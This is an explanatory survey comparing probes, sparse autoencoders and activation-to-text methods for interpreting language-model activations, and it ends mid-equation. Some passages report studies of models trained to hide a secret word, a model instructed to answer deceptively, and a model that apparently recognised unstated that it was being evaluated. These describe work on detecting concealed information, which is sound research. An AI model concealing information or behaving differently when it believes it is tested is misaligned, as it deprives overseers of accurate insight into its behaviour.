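# Sparse autoencoders, probes and natural-language explanations of model activations compared

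## An activation and three ways to read it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and revises those numbers layer by layer until the last layer produces a prediction. The intermediate lists are the model's activations, and they can contain information that never appears in the model's output. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks, and they have built several kinds of tool to read activations. A probe returns a score for one chosen property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a few components from a large learned dictionary. Translation methods, the newest tools, return free text about the activation.

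A small experiment shows why people might want such tools. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The copies rarely said the word. For the copies trained to stay cooperative, a translation method that read their activations while they gave hints named the exact word in 93% of cases. A person might also have guessed the word from the hints, so this figure does not show how much the activations add.

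### Where an activation sits

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both read from a running vector and add their result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream: the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Normalisation steps aside, its value after layer ℓ is

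h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the embedding, the vector with which the token enters the network. An activation is the value of such a vector at one layer and one token position. Some tools read the output of a single attention module or MLP, but most read the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A text of 1,000 tokens passing through 50 layers therefore leaves 50,000 separate activations, and because attention copies information forward from earlier tokens, the one at the last word of a sentence may hold something about the whole sentence.

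Anyone who reads activations has to choose a layer, and researchers choose differently. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their translation method on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model and tested it at 50%. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ran their main evaluations at a layer two-thirds of the way through. Two tools may disagree about a model just because they read activations from different layers.

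### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is little reason to expect each number in a residual stream activation to have its own meaning. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates. Individual neurons inside an MLP are more likely to be meaningful, since a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Some do track a single property, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

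Two hypotheses may explain this. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a property, such as "this text is a question", as a direction in activation space. When several properties are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction taken to represent one property. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the representation is linear. The model almost certainly uses a nonlinear computation to work out from the words whether a property is present.

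Under the superposition hypothesis, models also store more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for many more at nearly right angles. Features stored at nearly right angles interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This does little harm if each feature is rarely active. In the same paper, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it began to store extra ones at an angle to each other. A neuron in such a network responds to several features because several feature directions lie close to its own.

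Because of interference, a linear probe could fail to recover a feature that a model stores linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that earlier work often treated as one: that a model stores features linearly, and that a linear readout can recover them. Suppose that at most k out of m features are active at once. With an unrestricted decoder, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover them all. A decoder that can only take weighted sums, as a linear probe does, needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of k. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

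Both hypotheses remain unproven. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks but said it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces rather than single directions. They add that even if one direction controls, for instance, whether a model refuses a request, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

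### What goes in and what comes out

A probe is a classifier trained on labeled activations to detect a property the researcher chose in advance. For example, a researcher might collect activations from true and false statements, label them, and train the probe to tell them apart. A linear probe has one weight per dimension of the activation and uses these weights to compute a single score.

An SAE trains on unlabelled activations from a large body of text. It learns to rebuild each activation accurately from few dictionary entries. For each activation, it produces a list of weights, one per entry and nearly all of them zero. The dictionaries are large, with 16,384 entries in a publicly released one for Google's Gemma-2-9B. The entries have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts where an entry is active and write a feature label for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders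 Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts SAEs, which learn their own vocabulary and get labels by later inspection, with natural language autoencoders, which belong to the third family and use ordinary English from the start.

Translation methods take one or more activations and return text, but they differ in the training data they need. An activation oracle (AO) is a language model, usually a copy of the one under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. It trains partly on questions with known answers, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" for the activations of a film review. It also trains to predict the words before or after the passage the activations came from, which can be done with any text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models trained together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the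 activation from the description. It needs no question-answer pairs. The word "unsupervised" in the title of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper is mostly accurate, but both models first train on text summaries written by another language model, because without this step the descriptions were nonsense.

Natural-language methods differ from probes and sparse autoencoders in that their output is open-ended. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a method with a fixed vocabulary can express an interpretation only as a weighted sum of the items in that vocabulary. A sentence can also describe how the items relate, but it may be false. They found that their NLAs made false claims about details of the input text at a substantial rate.

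### How the families developed

Probing is the oldest of the three. Researchers in language processing popularised probing classifiers from about 2015, and Barez and colleagues date the method's most productive years to 2016–2019, when many researchers tested whether they could extract sentence length or syntactic categories from a given layer. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation and lists the words the model would predict from there. It needs no training, but it can only output a ranking of vocabulary tokens.

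SAEs build on sparse coding research from the 1990s. Researchers first applied them to language models in 2023, and by mid-2024 they had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. SelfIE and Patchscopes took the first steps towards free-text explanations in 2024. Both patch an activation into a prompt and have the unmodified model describe it. LatentQA, also from 2024, fine-tuned a model for this task on questions about system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training data and introduced activation oracles in December 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced NLAs in May 2026, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) credits Chalnev with proposing the idea independently.

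### One activation, three readings

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how the families can part ways. Take the activation h = (1.2, 1.6) and a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1:

- d₁ = (1, 0), which might stand for "about France"
- d₂ = (0, 1), "about food"
- d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), "French cooking"

Three features in two dimensions is superposition on the smallest scale. Two recipes rebuild h exactly:

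h = 1.2 d₁ + 1.6 d₂ (total weight 2.8)

h = 2 d₃ (total weight 2)

A sparse code chooses the recipe with the smallest total weight. It therefore returns d₃ with weight 2 and gives d₁ and d₂ a weight of zero. According to the dictionary, "about France" is absent. (A real SAE only approximates this choice, because it computes its weights in one pass instead of solving the minimisation afresh for every activation.)

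A probe along d₁ gives h a score of 1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 0 = 1.2, which indicates that "about France" is clearly present. If the true recipe is 2 d₃, the whole score is interference, since d₃ overlaps with d₁ by 0.6 and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) would avoid this interference, because it gives 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₃. It scores h at zero, in agreement with the dictionary. But it gives −0.75 for d₂, so any text about food would count as evidence against France. In two dimensions, no set of weights can respond to d₁ while giving 0 for both d₂ and d₃.

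Either "a passage on French cooking" or "concerns France and food" would be a fair written description of h.

We can't tell from h which recipe is the true one, because both produce the same numbers. The dictionary's zero depends on the assumption that few features are active at once, and the probe's 1.2 depends on the choice to measure along d₁. Both methods worked as intended. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that in real dictionaries, too, an inactive entry does not mean the information is absent, because a specialised entry may represent part of what a broader one otherwise would.

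Sometimes the tool is at fault. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained oracles on the activations of their word-hiding models, expecting these oracles to be specialists. An ordinary oracle named the hidden word in 94% of cases, but an oracle trained on a model hiding that same word named it in only 35%. Linear probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracle, which had apparently learned not to output it.

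### Present, used, causal, believed

Suppose all the tools find "this statement is false" in an activation. That could still mean four different things: the information is present, the model uses it, it causes a particular output, or the model believes the statement is false. These claims are easy to confuse when reporting results.

A probe tests for presence, the weakest of these. Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows that activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions. Even presence takes some care to establish. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, but the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have learned to recognise the model rather than the word.

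*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the SAE features that align with a probe also affect the model's answers. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each lines up with the direction of an existing truth probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in each. Only 11–14% of the top features appeared on both lists. When the researchers removed these shared features, the answer flipped on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The shared features were bound to have a larger effect, since the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. But the experiment does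 show, for one model and one task, that most of the features closest to a good probe have little to do with what the model says.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count easily, but swapping activations did not change the model's count.

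Changing an activation can affect the output through a route that the model does not normally take, so the effect alone does not show that the model uses the activation that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the edited direction combined two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could drive the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer, which seemed to reveal a mechanism that the unedited model did not have. An intervention can also miss a feature that the model does use, because the answer may stay the same without it if a second pathway carries the same information.

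Belief is the hardest of the four to establish but the easiest to write down, especially with tools that work in sentences. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers ask an activation oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and compare how strongly it favours each answer. The word "believe" comes from their question, and they measure how the oracle, a second model, completes a sentence when given an activation from the first.

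Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write in their abstract of cases where Claude, Anthropic's model, "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. They later concede that a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. They therefore varied the situation in ways that ought to make such a belief more or less likely, for example by making a test scenario more realistic, and found that mentions of evaluation in the NLA's descriptions rose and fell accordingly. But the check on ordinary use also flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The presence of that topic in the text is no reason to think the model believed it was being tested.

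## Building a feature dictionary and naming its features

To build a feature dictionary, a researcher records a model's activations at one layer and trains an SAE on them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They recorded residual stream activations over 500 million tokens of web text at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Each activation has 2,304 dimensions, and their dictionary had 32 times as many entries, or 73,728. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU.

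The researcher has to choose the layer and the width (the number of entries) in advance. A dictionary describes only the layer it comes from. A wider one has room for narrower features, but it takes more compute to train and more work to label.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of weights z, and the decoder turns the weights back into an approximate activation ĥ:

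z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the weights to zero. Each feature has a row in W_enc that determines which activations switch it on, and a column in W_dec that is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The b terms are constants that training also adjusts.

In the original design, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the weights in z)

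The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty, which discourages using many features or large weights. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers often fix every decoder direction at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by doubling a direction's length and halving its weight.

The L1 penalty has a side effect: it shrinks the weights of the features that remain active. Suppose that one feature alone should rebuild an activation, with a weight of a. Training minimises (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the weight always comes out too low. Newer designs avoid this by limiting which features can be active:

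- TopK keeps the k largest weights for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a whole batch of activations, with an average of k for each. After training, it uses a fixed threshold instead.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. It leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero.

For example, suppose k is 2 and the encoder computes the values 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 for one token and 2.5, 2.2 and 2.0 for another. TopK keeps the two largest values for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across both tokens, which are 3.0 from the first and all three from the second. BatchTopK's approach suits text in which some tokens carry more information than others. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that it had mixed results against JumpReLU when researchers measured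 how much the reconstructions worsened the model's predictions.

Transcoders and crosscoders use similar dictionaries for other purposes. A transcoder uses the input of a component, such as an MLP, to predict its output, so the transcoder's features describe a step in the computation. A crosscoder uses one shared list of weights to rebuild activations from several layers or several models.

### Writing and scoring labels

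To label a feature, a researcher usually collects the texts that activate it most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts per feature and got labels like "terms related to measurements and quantities".

They then scored each label on 100 further texts. The feature was active on 50 of these, at varying strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which they chose at random. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used only the label to predict which texts would activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

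An older method also tests whether the label predicts how active the feature is. A model uses the label to estimate the feature's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between the estimates and the real values. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to SAEs for image models. Reconstruction quality, sparsity and other standard measures correlated neither with each other nor with the label score, so a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may still be hard to label.

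Labelling features is expensive at scale. The researchers who introduced activation oracles trained a BatchTopK dictionary of 65,000 features for each of three layers of Qwen3-8B. They generated labels for the first 20,000 features in each dictionary and kept those that scored above 80%, which left about 45,000. This cost roughly $1,000, or just under two cents per feature labelled. Labelling all three dictionaries in full would have cost more than $3,000 at the same rate. They gave the cost as one reason for not taking the work further.

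### Why a label can score well and still be wrong

Researchers use labelled features as inputs to classifiers, as directions for steering, and as leads in auditing games, which are tests where investigators look for a trait deliberately trained into a model. All of these uses can go wrong if the label is wrong, and a label can be wrong even when it has a high score.

A feature might respond to the word "court" only in legal documents. The texts that activate it most are all legal, so the labelling model might call it "legal text". This label would score well in the scoring test, because the active examples are legal and the random ones mostly are not. To discover that the label is too broad, the researcher would need to include legal texts on which the feature is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend including such examples, known as hard negatives, and checking whether the same label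 fits unrelated features equally well.

Even an accurate label of this kind describes only when a feature is active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied how features affect the output. They applied the logit lens to each decoder direction to list the tokens the feature makes more likely. For about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the top tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", though this share depends on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose.

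They then removed some of these features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B while the models were running. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than removing a feature of similar size without a coherent token group. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the features without a coherent group. So for some features, the weights alone are enough to predict an effect on the output, which an experiment can then confirm. Many of the others may have effects that a list of tokens cannot show, such as directing attention in the next layer.

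Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also start from the decoder direction but train a language model to describe it. They add the direction to the model's activations partway through a fixed prompt and fine-tune the later layers to write the feature's label. The trained model can label new features without a search for texts that activate them. It also works on other dictionaries and, with a small adapter, on features from other models.

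A judge model compared the new labels with existing ones. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the two agreed for 52–56% of features sampled from across a dictionary at layer 16. Agreement reached about 80% for low-numbered features, which training prioritises in this kind of dictionary. At layer 53, it was about 25% for features sampled from across the dictionary.

These figures do not measure how often the labels are right, because Meng and colleagues took both their training labels and their reference labels from the usual method, in which a model reads the texts that most activate a feature. Their model could have learned that method's mistakes, and where it disagrees with a reference label, either could be wrong. The activation oracle researchers tried something similar with their 45,000 labels. Their oracle became much better at describing features but did not beat the ordinary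 GPT-5 mini method.

### Split, absorbed and missing features

Some problems arise before labelling, because training can merge two features into one dictionary entry. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "cat" as two directions at right angles, and its activation on the word "cat" is their sum. A single entry pointing between the two can rebuild that activation with less total weight than two separate entries. The combined entry therefore lowers the L1 penalty during training, and under TopK it frees a place for another feature.

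After training, an "animal" feature may be active on dogs and horses but not on cats. This is called absorption, because a narrower "cat" feature has absorbed part of the broader one. In feature splitting, several features together cover a concept, and each covers only part of it.

To test for absorption, a researcher can train a linear probe for the broad property and look for texts where the probe detects the property but the feature for it is inactive. If a narrower feature is active on those texts and its direction overlaps with the probe's, that narrower feature has probably absorbed the property.

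If a classifier becomes much more accurate when it can use several features instead of one, the dictionary may have split a concept among them. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries, accuracy on properties such as sentiment and profession rose from 72% with the single best feature to 85% with the best five. But accuracy also rose from 69% to 80% in a dictionary with random directions, so such a rise doesn't prove that training split a concept.

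A dictionary can also miss features. The loss is an average over the training text, so a feature that is active once in 300,000 tokens has almost no effect on it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined an average of 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained SAEs with the correct numbers of entries and active features.

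When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains a series of nested dictionaries) recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent directions.

When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three still recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In another synthetic experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50. With a real model, nobody knows the right value of k. Training on more text about a rare subject can improve coverage of that subject, but only if the researcher knows to look for it.

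The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that an SAE fails to rebuild. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of this error, so the error has structure that the dictionary has not captured. To measure how much the error matters, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and see how much worse the model's predictions become.

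The error can also distort experiments in which a researcher edits features. If the researcher changes the weights from z to z′ and gives the model the new reconstruction, the model loses the error as well, and the measured effect combines both changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by adding only the difference to the original activation:

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

### Random seeds and massive activations

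Training starts from random numbers, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary from the same model and data. To compare two dictionaries, researchers usually take each feature in one and look for a similar direction in the other, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Delisle and Tan cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that two dictionaries for Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features.

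Delisle and Tan found that the most important features were less stable across seeds than features overall. They trained TopK dictionaries for ten models and ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. They counted a feature as shared if a dictionary from another seed had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In five of the models, dictionaries shared 47–63% of all their features, but only 5–11% of their 50 most important ones.

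They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These values concentrate the models' attention on particular tokens, often regardless of what the text is about. Because the values are so large, 70–99.9% of the variance in the models' middle layers lies along a single direction.

An SAE can rebuild one large direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the SAE has to rebuild the vector (1.2, 0). It can use one feature pointing along (1, 0) with a weight of 1.2. It can also use two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), with a weight of 1 each, because their second components cancel. TopK limits the number of active features but not the size of their weights, so the two solutions are equally good under TopK if there is room for both features. The random seed then determines which set of features the SAE learns.

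This also explains why these features look so important. If a researcher removes one of the two, the other's second component no longer cancels, and the model receives a large unwanted signal. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction. This did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

An L1 penalty should help because the single feature has a total weight of 1.2, compared with 2 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to a TopK dictionary for GPT-2, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. In all eight models they tested, dictionaries with the original L1 design shared at least 95% of their top 50.

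Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the SAE does no better than guessing the mean activation and 1 if it is perfect. If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ (1 − FVE) / (1 − w)

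For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The problem is milder in some publicly released dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is about twice the reported figure.

Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the shared portion of the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the damage from replacing activations with reconstructions by up to 44%. But dictionaries still shared only 44–68% of their features overall, so massive activations explain why the top of the ranking is so unstable, while much of the disagreement between seeds has some other cause.

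### Comparing SAEs with random baselines

If a dictionary has learned a model's real features, it should do much better than one made partly of random numbers. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three baselines. In the first, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In the second, they let the decoder directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, they fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained the encoder's thresholds and the decoder.

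The comparison with fully trained SAEs covered reconstruction, label scores, classification with a single feature, and causal editing. An edit might replace some of the feature weights for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

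These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features:

| Dictionary | FVE | Classification accuracy, one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The average label score was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random start. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests cannot show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

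The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. It compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test, and no single baseline matched it on all of them. Across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs had a significantly higher FVE in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at classification in 21 and at causal editing in 20, with only three seeds per dictionary.

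The baseline that did best overall is also less random than it sounds. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows only about 0.3, classification accuracy fell slightly to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. Random directions therefore account for much of the performance on these two tests, but some of the rest may come from learning.

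The encoder also matters because it determines which texts activate a feature, and label scores depend on those texts. Both baselines with a random or nearly random decoder had a fully trained encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features had a label score above 0.7.

The editing test is of little use outside layer 12. At the other two layers, every dictionary, trained or random, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, because it fails to change the intended fact but preserves all the others.

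In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got label scores similar to those for trained transformers. One likely reason is that text itself has patterns, such as repeated words. Even a random network gives a repeated word similar activations each time, so an SAE can find features that activate on particular words.

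Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted this result but thought the automated labelling method could partly explain it, according to a comment in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests and the source of several that Korznikov and colleagues used. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, and that the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than the field had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues' main tests didn't include either rejected measure, but a weak test may still partly explain why a trained and a random dictionary get similar scores.

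### Which features hold up across seeds

Two features with similar directions may still be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore tests whether matched features have similar effects on a model's output. Li trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on two image models, using five seeds in each of three settings, and matched features between seeds by direction. Li then removed a feature from the image model's activations, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature.

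Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li matched trained features with features from SAEs with random decoder directions, but this result was almost certain, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The 12–70% pass rate is more informative because it shows that some features have nearly the same effect whichever seed produced them, while many others do not.

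Features that do not recur individually across training seeds may still recur as a group. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that dictionaries trained with different seeds often divide largely the same region of activation space in different ways. The features that do recur individually carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

Li also found a way to predict which features would pass that takes little compute. He checked whether a pair's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 and its encoder directions at least 0.71. This test misclassified at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting. If the same holds for language models, which Li did not test, researchers could train a second dictionary and check which features recur before labeling them.

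## Training a model to describe activations in words

A feature label describes one dictionary entry, so a reader interpreting an activation with a dictionary has to combine the labels of many entries. Translation methods describe the activation itself. The methods that fine-tune a model to do this differ mainly in where the training signal comes from.

### Descriptions from an untrained model

SelfIE and Patchscopes, which require no training, start with a prompt containing a placeholder, such as "The meaning of X is". The researcher runs the model on this prompt but replaces the vector at X with the activation under study. The model's continuation of the sentence serves as the description.

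A model's early layers normally receive token embeddings, and an activation from a middle layer can differ from these in both length and direction. Barez and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution problem. Fine-tuning addresses it by training the model on such inputs.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured how much this training helps. They inserted SAE feature directions into Llama-3.1-8B and had it describe the texts that activate each feature. A judge model compared the descriptions with existing feature labels and scored them from 0 to 100. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 40, even though the researchers tried five lengths for each inserted vector and kept the best result. A fine-tuned copy scored 76. Copying the label of the most similar feature in the training set scored 59.

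Some of this gap may be due to style, since the fine-tuned copy had trained on labels from the same source. Li and colleagues also checked how well each description predicted the feature's activity on new text, and the correlation rose only from 0.36 to 0.45. For whole activations, which the copy had not trained on, it rose from 0.43 to 0.50.

### LatentQA

Fine-tuning needs activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody can write the correct description by looking at an activation. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) avoided this problem by putting known information into the activations. They placed an instruction, called the control, before an ordinary piece of text, called the stimulus. The control might tell the model to talk like a pirate. When the model processes both, attention carries information about the control into the activations of the stimulus.

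Pan and colleagues then had GPT write questions and answers about the control. They inserted the activations from the stimulus into a copy of the model, added a question, and trained the copy to produce the answer. They did not give the copy the control, so it had to get the answer from the activations.

The training answers describe what the researchers put in the prompt, which is not always what the model did with it. If the model ignores an instruction to talk like a pirate, the training answer still mentions pirates. The method also works only where researchers can put the answer in the prompt or get it another way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the main limit of supervised methods, because it keeps the training data narrow, so the trained model has to generalise a lot.

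### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues kept the question-and-answer format but widened the training data. The prompt for their activation oracle contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v to the vector h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

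This rescales v to the length of h before adding it to h. The oracle can therefore accept inputs of very different lengths, including SAE directions and differences between two activations, but it loses any information in the length of v. Pan and colleagues replaced h instead of adding to it, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, activations grew excessively during training.

The oracle trains on three kinds of data:

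- Question answering uses Pan and colleagues' examples, with questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- Yes/no classification turns seven existing datasets into questions, such as whether a statement is true.
- Context prediction supplies the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens, and the oracle has to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The supplied and predicted tokens never overlap.

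Context prediction made up about 60% of the roughly one million examples. Training took 10 hours of H100 GPU time for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Karvonen and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and tested the oracles on tasks unlike the training data. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and task, and was within error of the best in the other two. In one task, they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracles the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, open models without oracle training were right about 5% of the time and fully trained oracles about 14%. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model.

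More datasets also meant more examples, so the researchers ran a second comparison with the total fixed at 400,000. Replacing 60% of the question answering and classification data with context prediction improved most scores, which suggests that variety helps even without more examples. Training on the full million examples gave better results still.

Training on more varied data also made results less sensitive to the learning rate. An oracle trained only on question answering scored 91% on a task about inferring the user's gender with the best learning rate, but 65% with the second-best. However, that oracle was already within error of the best earlier activation-based methods on all three secret-keeping tests, so the extra data helped little on some tasks.

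### Natural language autoencoders

In an NLA, one model, the activation verbalizer (AV), describes activations in words, and another, the activation reconstructor (AR), rebuilds the activations from those descriptions. Training doesn't require known answers, because the training signal is how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals.

The AV is a copy of the target model. Its prompt includes instructions and one special token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace this token's embedding with the activation, scaled to a fixed length. The AR is also a copy, but with only the layers up to the one under study. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map with a constant term turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

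The first stage of training, called the warm start, uses summaries written by another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The AV learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the AR learns to produce the activation from the summary.

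Claude never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. Its instructions also told it to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'". The summaries therefore shape the format of later descriptions and the language used to describe the target model. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, both parts train together to minimise

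L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

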